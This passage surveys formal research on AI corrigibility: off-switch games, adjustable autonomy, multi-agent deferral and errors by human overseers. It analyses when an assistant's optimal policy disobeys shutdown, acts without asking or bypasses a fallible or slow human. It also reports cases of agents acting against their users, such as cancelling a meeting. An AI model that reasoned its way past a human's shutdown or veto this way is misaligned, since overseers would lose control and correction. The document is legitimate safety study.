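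Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, action A is worth −1 to the human, and action B is worth +1. The assistant proposes A and the human tells it to switch off. If this were the only round, the assistant would have no reason to disobey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose B in the next, since B could bring in 99 by the end. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action but lets the assistant stay on. If she still chooses shutdown, the assistant can infer that she sees no value in anything else it might propose. This works only if she knows what those other proposals would be worth, which is a strong assumption for a person supervising a long task.

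The second change is to let the human make mistakes. If she tells the assistant to switch off in 10% of the cases where its plan is good, an assistant that knows this may sometimes have reason to ignore her. Freedman and Gleave expect more errors with long conditional plans, because these are harder to judge than a single action. They argue for this informally and don't test it. They propose that the human judge only small steps, by approving a plan only if it asks her again before each action.

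This remedy requires many more questions, so it depends on the third assumption, that asking for feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. Suppose that each question in the running example reduces the payoff by 1. A single question about the whole action still leaves a net gain of 3. If the action is divided into ten steps, each with a tenth of the value and its own check, the incentive to defer on each step is only 0.4. That is less than the 1 lost by asking, so the assistant asks about none of them. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks for permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but she would find it practically useless. The best assistant in their game will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when it is unsure.

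Freedman and Gleave conclude that the corrigibility result is fragile, since small and reasonable changes to the game break it. They also observe that their incorrigible assistants typically pause, wait for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that the human has just rejected. They suggest that such "near-corrigible" behaviour may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and call for research on how to define it and how reliable it is. The suggestion best fits their first case, where the assistant disobeys the shutdown order but also drops the rejected action. An assistant that thinks the human has made a mistake may go ahead with the action she tried to stop, and one that decides a question is not worth asking never gives her the chance to reject its plan.

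In the comments on the post, Gleave doubted that strict corrigibility is desirable, since he wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. He would prefer one that asks when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Rohin Shah, whose work on assistance games Gleave had cited, replied that he had never seen shutdown as an advantage of assistance games over ordinary reward learning, because the best policies under both would tend to avoid being shut down. Another commenter wanted research on whether a nearly corrigible agent would edit itself to become more corrigible after criticism.

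Freedman clarified that she was claiming only that some of the failures in the post involved near-corrigible behaviour, not that assistance games produce it in general. She also agreed with a reader's concern about judging one action at a time, because nobody has a general way to decide what counts as one action. "Make paperclips" could mean running a factory or bending a piece of wire, and the choice determines how many questions the human has to answer.

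### How long an answer is worth waiting for

Now suppose that questions are free again, but the human always takes t hours to reply and the action loses 10% of its remaining value every hour. Deferring is then worth 8 × 0.9^t, which stays above the 4 from acting at once for about 6.6 hours. A more confident assistant should wait much less time. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, deferring is worth 9.9 before any delay and acting is worth 9.7, so deferring is better only if the reply takes less than about 12 minutes.

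People don't usually take the same time over every reply. Let the human answer in any given hour with probability a, and count her answer as arriving at the end of that hour. If the assistant keeps waiting until she replies, deferring is worth

8 × [0.9a + 0.9²a(1 − a) + 0.9³a(1 − a)² + …] = 7.2a / (0.1 + 0.9a)

This is greater than 4 if a is above 1/9, or about 0.11. When the human had only one chance to answer and the assistant then stayed idle, a had to be above 0.5. (The figure is 0.56 if the action also loses 10% of its value during that one period.)

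The thresholds differ so much because silence loses different amounts of the action's value. If the human has one chance to answer and misses it, an assistant that does nothing by default loses all of that value. If she is slow, an hour of silence loses a tenth of what remains, and she may still answer in the next hour. The case for deferring therefore depends on how often an absent human answers at all, and on how quickly a slow one answers compared with how quickly the action loses value. A designer can make an assistant more willing to defer by keeping the request open for longer, even if the human is no more attentive.

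Whether to wait depends on how the delays are spread out as well as on their average. With this kind of decay, it is worth waiting for someone who takes eight hours on average and is equally likely to reply in any hour, but not for someone who always takes exactly seven hours. The first person's quick replies make up for her slow ones, because each extra hour of delay loses less value than the one before.

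If a stays constant, an assistant that was right to start waiting is right to continue, because each silent hour reduces the value of acting and the value of waiting by the same proportion. In practice, a long silence is also evidence that nobody is there. Suppose the assistant thinks the human is equally likely to be at her desk, where she has a 50% chance of answering each hour, or gone for the day. The probability that she is at her desk falls to a third after one silent hour and a fifth after two. Waiting another hour is worthwhile only if this probability is above about 0.22, so the assistant should wait two hours and then act.

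### Handing over a decision and taking it back

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe an assistant that had to make this kind of choice every day. In 2000, their research group at the University of Southern California used software agents called Fridays, one for each person, to reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. A Friday often had to decide whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late. The user knew better than the agent whether she would be late, but if the agent waited for her answer, her colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room.

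The first version learned from its user's past choices when to ask her and when to decide alone. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and her colleagues wasted time waiting for a meeting that might not happen. Scerri and colleagues then had the agents decide for themselves after five minutes, whether a mistake would be trivial or serious. This also went wrong. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

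Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for handing over a decision, taking it back and changing the team's arrangements to buy time. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. In a longer strategy, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, keep waiting for her answer and finally make the decision itself.

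Their model has four parts: the expected quality of each party's decision, the probability of a response at each moment, the cost W(t) of having no decision by time t, and the price and effect of a postponement. Let Q_H and Q_A be the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, which may change over time in the full model but are constant here. If P(t) is the probability density of her response time, the value of asking her and taking the decision back at time T is

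∫₀ᵀ P(t)·(Q_H − W(t)) dt + Pr(no answer by T)·(Q_A − W(T))

The integral covers the cases in which she answers in time, and the other term covers those in which the agent has to decide.

By the formula, the agent should wait as long as the chance of an answer in the next minute, multiplied by Q_H − Q_A, is greater than the loss from that minute's delay. After that, it should take the decision back. Suppose her decision is better by 4, as in the running example, and waiting reduces the payoff by 0.1 a minute at first, with the rate doubling every five minutes. Scerri and colleagues report that users at their workstations took five minutes to respond on average. If her chance of responding is constant, the expected gain from waiting another minute is about 0.8, and the agent should take the decision back after 15 minutes. Users contacted on a handheld device took an hour on average. The expected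 gain is then only about 0.07, so the agent shouldn't wait at all.

The table gives the values that Scerri and colleagues calculated for several strategies in their own system.

| Situation | Agent decides alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then take back | Ask, postpone, then take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
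| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking is clearly worthwhile in the first three situations, as long as the agent eventually stops waiting and decides for itself. In the last situation, the user is so unlikely to reply in time that asking is no better than deciding alone.

No real meeting could cost 10¹⁷ on this scale. Losses that large come from assuming that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, and the advice to take control back depends on the same assumption. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent should take a decision back only if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement. If costs rise at a steady rate and her chance of responding stays the same, that point never comes for an agent that was right to ask, and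 it should leave the decision with her for as long as she takes. Whether a slow human keeps control therefore depends on how the cost of delay changes over time as well as on its size.

Postponing the meeting is most useful when the user responds at a moderate speed. A quick user would have answered anyway, and a very slow one probably won't answer even with the extra time. Scerri et al. also found that their agents asked most often when keeping colleagues waiting did moderate harm. When it did little harm, so did a wrong guess, and the agent could decide alone. When it did a lot of harm, the agent couldn't risk waiting for a reply that might not come.

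The revised Fridays chose their strategies by planning ahead over 2,800 possible states for each meeting. Ten people used the system heavily for about six months, and Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the earlier disasters. This is encouraging, but the group was small and included the system's designers, and there was no comparison group. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Users could also forbid an agent to act without them in particular situations, even if it calculated that acting was the best choice.

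Scerri and colleagues criticise LookOut for ignoring the possibility that the user answers late or not at all. The criticism applies to Horvitz's formula, but the program itself stopped waiting for an answer after a while. A simple time-out was enough because nobody else needed the result.

### Answers that arrive after the work has begun

An assistant can also start work as soon as it has asked, and stop if the human objects. Suppose that in the running example the action's benefit or harm builds up evenly, and a fraction C of the work is complete and irreversible when she answers. Starting at once is then worth 8 − 4C, because she can prevent only the remaining harm. If her answer takes three hours, waiting for it before acting is worth about 5.8, so starting at once is better if C is below about 0.54. But if the first step does all the harm, as when the assistant sends an email, her objection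 comes too late to prevent it.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a similar limit for AI agents that carry out long tasks with incomplete instructions. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, then

value of the information at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

They expected information about a task's goal to lose value quickly when delayed, because the goal shapes nearly everything the agent does. Information about an input, such as which file to use, should lose value more slowly, because the input affects fewer steps and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

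To test this, Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from the instructions for each task and supplied it later in a message from the user. The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model typically needed with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing. It covered four language models, 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs. The figures below are the average probabilities that at least one of three attempts succeeds, for two of the three sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and use software tools, while SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to computer code.

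| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

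On the short tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it after 30% lost three quarters of the benefit, and learning it after 70% gave no benefit. The benefit declined much more slowly on the code repairs. Even agents that learned the goal after 90% of the usual number of actions succeeded far more often than agents that never learned it.

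Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the general claim in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none at all. In the code repairs, agents that received a clarification at the 70% or 90% mark still succeeded more often than agents that received none. On MCP-Atlas, agents did clearly worse than uninformed ones in two cases, when they received information about inputs at the 90% mark and when they received background knowledge at the 70% mark. The second figure rests on only five combinations of task and model. The sharp early decline is also less certain than it looks, since the MCP-Atlas figures for goals rest on 18 such combinations. The slow decline in the code repairs may be partly an artefact, because some of those tasks took only one action when the agent had complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.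 On the third set of tasks, which simulates office work, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little visible difference.

Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, an agent with complete instructions would have skipped none of the actions taken before a message at 10%, but about 22% of those taken before a message at 90%. Gulati and colleagues treat this share as an upper limit on the waste, because the agent may have learned something useful from some of the extra actions.

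The trials measure delay in actions, but people take minutes or hours to reply. A person who answers within five minutes, like the Fridays' users at their desks, may seem prompt to a colleague but would be too late for an agent that finishes a 20-action task in two minutes. As agents become faster, one that doesn't pause for her will have committed to more of its plan by the time she replies.

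## One human answering for many agents

When one person supervises several agents, her availability to each depends on how much the others ask. So far we have treated availability as a fixed property of the human. With several agents, that property describes only how often she turns to their questions, and she may have to do so several times before an agent at the back of the queue gets an answer.

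In the running example, the action loses 10% of its value every hour. If the human has a 0.5 probability of answering one question in any given hour, deferring is worth about 6.5 to the agent she answers first, 5.4 to the second, 4.4 to the third and 3.6 to the fourth. These figures extend the earlier calculation and are not a published result. Acting at once is worth 4, so the fourth agent does better to act at once, even though the human is as attentive as before.

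The agents also impose losses on each other. When one moves to the front of the queue, the agent it displaces loses about 1.2 and the one behind that loses about 1. An agent that considers only its own task ignores these losses, so it will sometimes ask when the group would be better off if it didn't.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) worked out how a group of agents should share one person's attention. They imagine a manager with several purchasing agents. Each agent doesn't know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in the records of earlier orders.

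To complete a task, an agent has to find out the requirement and also finish its independent work, such as comparing prices, which doesn't depend on the requirement. In each period it can do one unit of this work, search the records once or wait. The requirement is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. Every failure makes the agent less hopeful. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

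q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The agent can also send the human a question, which stays pending until she answers it or the agent finds the requirement and withdraws the question. While the question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching. In each period the human is available with probability a, and if she is available she can answer one question.

Each period in which a task is unfinished costs w, the task's delay weight, and each search costs c. (In the previous section, c was the query cost.) A question costs κ when the agent sends it, for the interruption, and η when the human answers it, for her time, so a question withdrawn before she answers costs only κ. A central controller makes all the agents' decisions and tries to minimise the expected total cost.

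Unlike the assistant in the off-switch game, agents in this model can't bypass the human by acting on a guess. The model is therefore about when to ask her, not whether to submit to her decision.

### Searching while a question is pending

Wang and colleagues call a task blocked if its independent work is finished and only the requirement is missing. Suppose the agent has already asked and the human is unavailable. It should then search again if and only if

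q(k)·(η + w/a) > c

The left side is the probability that the search succeeds multiplied by what a success would save. A success saves the human the effort of answering, η, and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods, each with a penalty of w. The interruption penalty κ doesn't appear because the agent already incurred it when it sent the question.

In Wang and colleagues' example, w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so a success saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3, so its expected gain is 0.9, far more than its cost c. The expected gain of another search is about 0.13 after four failures and about 0.07 after five, which is below c, so the agent stops. If the human were available only a tenth of the time, a success would save 11 and the agent would stop after seven failures.

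The best time to ask depends on κ, the penalty for interrupting the human. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if κ is at most 1.5, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. If κ is low, the agent sends its question immediately and searches while it waits. If κ is very high, it searches more times before asking than it would with a question already pending, because a success would still avoid the interruption.

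### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can have more need to ask than one without, even though it can keep busy while it looks for the answer itself. They compare two agents that differ only in whether they have one unit of independent work left. To keep the comparison simple, they set α = 1, so that a single search shows whether the requirement is in the records. In their illustration, w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1, and a = p = 0.5.

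The agent with no work left has an expected cost of 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. It therefore searches first and asks the human only if the search fails, so the probability that the human has to answer is 0.50.

For the agent with one unit of work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55. If it asks first and the human is available, she answers while it works, and the task is complete after one period. If she is away, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the requirement. She therefore has to answer unless she is away and the search succeeds, which has a probability of 0.25, so the probability that she has to answer is 0.75. A search takes up a period in which the agent could have worked, but the agent can work while it waits for her answer.

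The option to withdraw a question can have the same effect. If the agent with one unit of work had to stop searching once it asked, it would search first, at a cost of 3.60, and the human would answer with probability 0.50. If it can withdraw its question, it asks at once, which lowers the cost to 3.55 and raises the probability of an answer to 0.75. The task finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average, which outweighs the additional interruptions and answers.

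The human therefore answers 50% more questions for a saving of about 1.4%. The saving depends on how the designer values her time. If the cost of an answer to her were above 1.2 instead of 1, the agent with work left would go back to searching first. The pattern also appears beyond this example. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the best policy's expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every such setting, and in 19% to 40% of them it also raised the number of answers. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

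### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, a simple system would score each one by its own task, such as by the task's urgency, and have the human answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues use an example with three blocked tasks to show that no such score always gives the best order. In their example, the human is always available, one search settles whether the records contain the requirement, and searches and questions carry only small penalties.

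- Task A has a delay weight of 4, and its requirement is in the records with probability 0.75.
- Task B has a delay weight of 1 and a probability of 0.10.
- Task C has a delay weight of 0.5, and only the human can supply its requirement.

The table gives the expected total cost for each choice of first question, if the controller makes the best decisions afterwards.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
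|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A, the urgent task, while B's agent searches. That search will probably fail, but delaying B by another period does little harm. If C is also waiting, the human should answer B first while A's agent searches. That search will probably succeed and leave the human free to answer C, whereas answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. A fixed score for each task can't produce both orders, because neither A nor B has changed.

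Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated random sets of three tasks and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two was clearly better to answer first. Adding the third task reversed the order of the first two in 2.0% of these sets, and changed which question the human should actually answer first in 0.8%. A good score for each task would therefore usually give the right order in small groups like these.

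### The price of shared attention

The exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation built from pairs. The pairwise price of attention is the expected cost of two tasks that share a human, minus their cost if each had a human of its own. If both tasks are blocked and neither agent can find its requirement by searching, the price is

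min(w_i, w_j)/a

One task has to wait an extra 1/a periods on average, where a is the fraction of periods in which the human is available, and the less urgent task should be the one that waits. If the tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1 and the human is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two more periods on average, which adds 2 to the total weighted delay.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of a group by adding the cost of each task alone to the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal if at most two requirements are still missing. If only the human can supply the missing requirements, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

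Pairwise prices can fail to reflect a bottleneck that affects a larger group. Suppose a human who is always available has 12 agents, each with nine periods of work it can do before it needs an answer. She can answer any two of them in time, so the pairwise prices are zero at first, but she can't answer all 12 in nine periods. In this example, the policy costs 43% more than the best policy if it breaks ties by putting off questions, but is optimal if it breaks them by having her answer.

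Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, for which they could calculate the optimum. They compared it with three standard rules and with a "singleton" policy, which plans each task carefully but ignores the queue.

| Policy | Mean cost above optimum | Worst case | Mean saving from using pairwise prices instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
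| Singleton policy | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Finish the work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

The savings of 18% to 31% over the standard rules come mostly from planning well for each task, since the singleton policy does nearly as well on average. Accounting for the queue matters more in larger groups. In simulations, the pairwise policy's average saving over the singleton policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The pairwise policy made agents search more and ask less, because a successful search also frees the human to help another agent.

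In a case study, Wang and colleagues had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks. It had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery limit. Each search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts and superseded requirements. A script played the human. The pairwise policy had the lowest mean cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one.

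The pairwise policy had a clear advantage over the singleton policy only when the human was available a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5. A first search succeeded with probability 0.24. By the condition for blocked tasks, with w = 1 and η = 0.5, that search is worth 0.24 × (0.5 + 4) = 1.08 to an agent on its own, less than its cost. But if an equally urgent question that only the human can answer is also waiting, a success also saves that task a wait worth 4, which raises the value of the search to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04. In this setting, the singleton policy never searched, whereas the pairwise policy searched 3.6 times per group of four tasks and reduced the number of questions from 4.0 to 3.0.

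The average saving in this setting was 11.2%, but the standard deviation was 27.2 percentage points over only ten groups, so the runs alone are weak evidence. The mathematical model's prediction of a 9.4% saving is better support. The language model made no mistakes in any of its steps, so the study didn't test what happens when an agent misreads a record. The policies, rather than the language model, decided when to ask.

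The mathematical model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, but a record may be out of date and a hurried manager may give the wrong answer. It further assumes that the human answers one question at a time and that her availability in each period is independent of the last, but people often answer several questions in one sitting.

The controller also needs values for p, α and a. When Wang and colleagues set the policy's estimate of availability 0.2 too low, its mean cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to 0.74% in groups of four tasks, and the worst case reached 10.3%. The singleton policy did better with the same error, averaging 0.53%. This sensitivity is a weakness because the queue matters most when the human is hard to reach, which is also when her availability may be hard to estimate.

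### Acting because others will act

With a central controller, the agents also don't have to guess what the others will do. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), the agents choose for themselves instead. Each of two agents has one possible action, and both decide at the same time whether to act, defer to the human or switch themselves off. If only one action happens, it is worth u₁ to the human if it is the first agent's and u₂ if it is the second's. If both happen, they are worth f(u₁, u₂) together.

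Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. The human knows the true values and decides for every agent that defers. She answers immediately, so there is no queue. However, she is noisily rational, meaning she sometimes picks the worse option, especially when the options are close in value.

Agrawal and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. They call the group corrigible if both agents deferring is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which either agent would strictly prefer not to defer. An agent is individually corrigible if it would defer when the other switches off.

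If the values of the two actions add up, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, the group is corrigible if and only if each agent is individually corrigible. Whatever the second agent does adds the same amount to all three of the first agent's options, so it can't change which one is best. Agrawal and colleagues extend the argument to any number of agents.

If the joint value of two actions isn't the sum of their separate values, an agent that expects the other to act has to consider what its own action would add, f(u₁, u₂) − u₂. Suppose each agent has a bell-shaped belief about the value of its own action, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1. At the level of human error that Agrawal and colleagues use, an agent with this much uncertainty defers if the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5, so each agent would defer if it were alone. Now suppose the two actions together are worth 0.15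 more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that expects the other to act then values its own contribution at 0.55 and acts as well, so both agents bypassing the human is an equilibrium.

In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the first agent's estimate before the second's.

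| | Second agent acts | Second agent defers | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would defer if the other were off, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. But the first agent does better by acting, whether the second acts or defers. The second would defer if the first did, but it can work out that the first will act, so it does best to act too. The only equilibrium is for both to act, which by their own estimates leaves both agents worse off than if both had deferred. If an agent defers, the human can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and acting rules this out.

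By the marginal-contribution rule, both agents acting is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount. The example therefore isn't limited to agents with little reason to defer, even though its expected value of 0.48 is very close to the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining the two values and regard the additive case as the exception.

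The failure depends on the human making mistakes. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agent does and however the values combine. Agrawal and colleagues show this for agents that are certain of the values, and it also holds for uncertain agents by the same reasoning as Good's theorem. Theorem 1 therefore still holds with a second agent if the payoff is shared and the human never errs.

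Rival AI systems with different interests may also bypass their humans because each expects the other to act, even if both prefer mutual restraint. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. With payoffs invented for illustration, each system receives 6 if both defer and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other 2. The game has two equilibria, one where both defer and one where both act. A system that expects the other to act with probability r gets 4 − r from acting and 6 − 4r from deferring, so it should act if r is above two thirds.

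*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies a related two-agent game in which each agent chooses between two actions or lets the human choose for it. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them becomes more likely to defer as the human becomes less reliable. This reverses the effect of human error in the off-switch game with a single assistant, where a less reliable human always makes deferring less attractive.

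Under congestion, an agent that gives up waiting and acts alone shortens the queue, so the others have more reason to defer. Under rivalry, an agent that acts can give the others more reason to act too, so the failure may spread. A second supervisor would reduce congestion but wouldn't help the advertising agents, whose human already answers immediately. Giving each campaign its own budget might help them, because both agents would defer if the values of the campaigns added up.

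## The human who makes mistakes

The two advertising agents bypassed their human only because she sometimes chose wrongly. A single assistant can have the same reason to bypass her, even if she answers every request immediately. How much error it should tolerate depends on its own confidence and on the kind of mistakes she makes. As before, the calculations with the running example are not published results.

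Let ε be the probability that the human picks the worse option, whatever the action is worth. In the running example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − ε) − 4ε = 8 − 12ε. Acting is worth 4, so deferring is better if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

A confident assistant tolerates far fewer mistakes. Let b be the expected benefit that a perfect human's permission lets through and h the expected harm that her veto prevents, which are 8 and 4 here. Deferring is the assistant's best move if

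ε < min(b, h) / (b + h)

The right side is largest, at one half, when b and h are equal, because the assistant then has no preference between acting and not acting. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, b is 9.9 and h is 0.2, so it should defer only if she makes mistakes less than 2% of the time.

Deferring is worse than acting exactly when the action would still have a positive expected value after the human refused it. At ε = 0.4, for example, a refused action is still worth about 1.8 in expectation. An assistant that bypasses the human in this case expects it would disagree with her refusal.

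### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

A constant error rate is crude, since most people are less likely to make a serious mistake than a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model a noisily rational human, who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit her decisions approach coin tosses. If β is 10, she allows the good action in the running example 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, but she would allow an action worth −1 almost half the time. Deferring to her beats acting as long as β is below about 19. At that value she refuses the good action 37% of the time and allows the bad one 26% of the time.

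Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives a general formula for an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a belief, any smooth function f satisfies

E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]

where f′ is the slope of f. Putting π in place of f gives the value of deferring as μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives Δ. If μ is positive, the subtraction leaves −μ·(1 − E[π]) + σ²·E[π′], and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the action. If μ is negative, it leaves μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′], and E[π] is the probability that she allows it. In both cases μ is multiplied by the probability that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this event a correction, C, so that

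Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

(The proof sketch in the preprint matches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but the theorem is right.)

The term |μ|·Pr(C) is what the assistant would expect to lose if the human's corrections were random. The other term, σ²E[π′], is the expected gain from her corrections depending on the action's value. E[π′] is the average rate at which her probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and σ² is the assistant's uncertainty about that value. Δ is positive if E[π′] is greater than |μ|·Pr(C)/σ². If μ is zero, random corrections would lose nothing on average, so the assistant should defer to a noisily rational human for any finite β.

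For a normal belief, σ²·E[π′] is the covariance between the human's permission and the action's value. As with the random human, Δ can be positive only if this covariance is positive. The formula holds for any belief when it is written with the covariance, including the two-valued belief in the running example. With a perfect human it gives 4.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 4, and with β = 10 it gives about 2.9 − 4 × 0.39, or 1.4.

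Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and the child could hardly recognise a fault in its driving or respond to one sensibly. The argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

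Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car believes driving on is worth 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and that β for the child is 20. The child would stop the car 38% of the time. The expected loss from these corrections is about 3.8, while the covariance term is only about 0.05, so the car should keep driving. If the standard deviation were 30, the covariance term would be about 7.8 and the expected loss about 4.1, so the car should let even the child decide. The model overestimates the child, however, because a noisily rational human still responds to the true value of U. A real toddler wouldn't know that value, and errors from missing information need a different model.

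### Approving out of habit

A noisily rational human never allows a bad action more than half the time, but someone who has to answer many requests may approve nearly all of them without reading them. Suppose she allows every good action and stops a bad one with probability d. In the running example, deferring to her is worth 8 − 4(1 − d), so Δ = 4d. If she approves everything, d is zero, so asking her stops no bad actions and deferring is worth the same as acting. Any query cost then removes the incentive to defer. With a query cost of 1, deferring is worthwhile only if she stops more than a quarter of the bad actions.

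The same formula described an absent human whose assistant goes ahead if it hears nothing, with her availability replacing d. If she approves a request without reading it, the effect is the same as if she were away and the assistant went ahead, except that the record shows a human decision.

If the human also refuses a share r of the good actions, Δ = 4d − 8r. The table compares several kinds of human in the running example.

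| Human | Allows good action | Stops bad action | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| Errs one time in ten | 90% | 90% | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Noisily rational, β = 10 | 73% | 88% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Refuses a quarter of good actions | 75% | 100% | 6 | 2 |
| Misses half of bad actions | 100% | 50% | 6 | 2 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 | −2 |

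The human who refuses a quarter of the good actions and the human who fails to stop half of the bad ones give the assistant the same incentive to defer. But the first never lets the bad action through, while the second does in 10% of all cases. Δ measures how much the assistant expects to gain by deferring, so a designer who cares more about preventing harm than about average value can't use it to judge safety.

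Wängberg and colleagues give a version of the calculation that doesn't require a normal belief or a noisily rational human. They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. With only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as maximising the negative of one's utility, so this lets them use standard game theory. They then reduce the assistant's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average values of good and bad actions, and the human's reliability with each. Deferring is worth

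Pr(U ≥ 0)·g·E[U | U ≥ 0] + Pr(U < 0)·(1 − d)·E[U | U < 0]

where g is the probability that she allows a good action and d the probability that she stops a bad one. Acting is better than deferring if the benefits she would wrongly refuse outweigh the harms she would rightly stop. (The theorem and its corollary contain slips as printed, and this is the version that follows from the definitions.)

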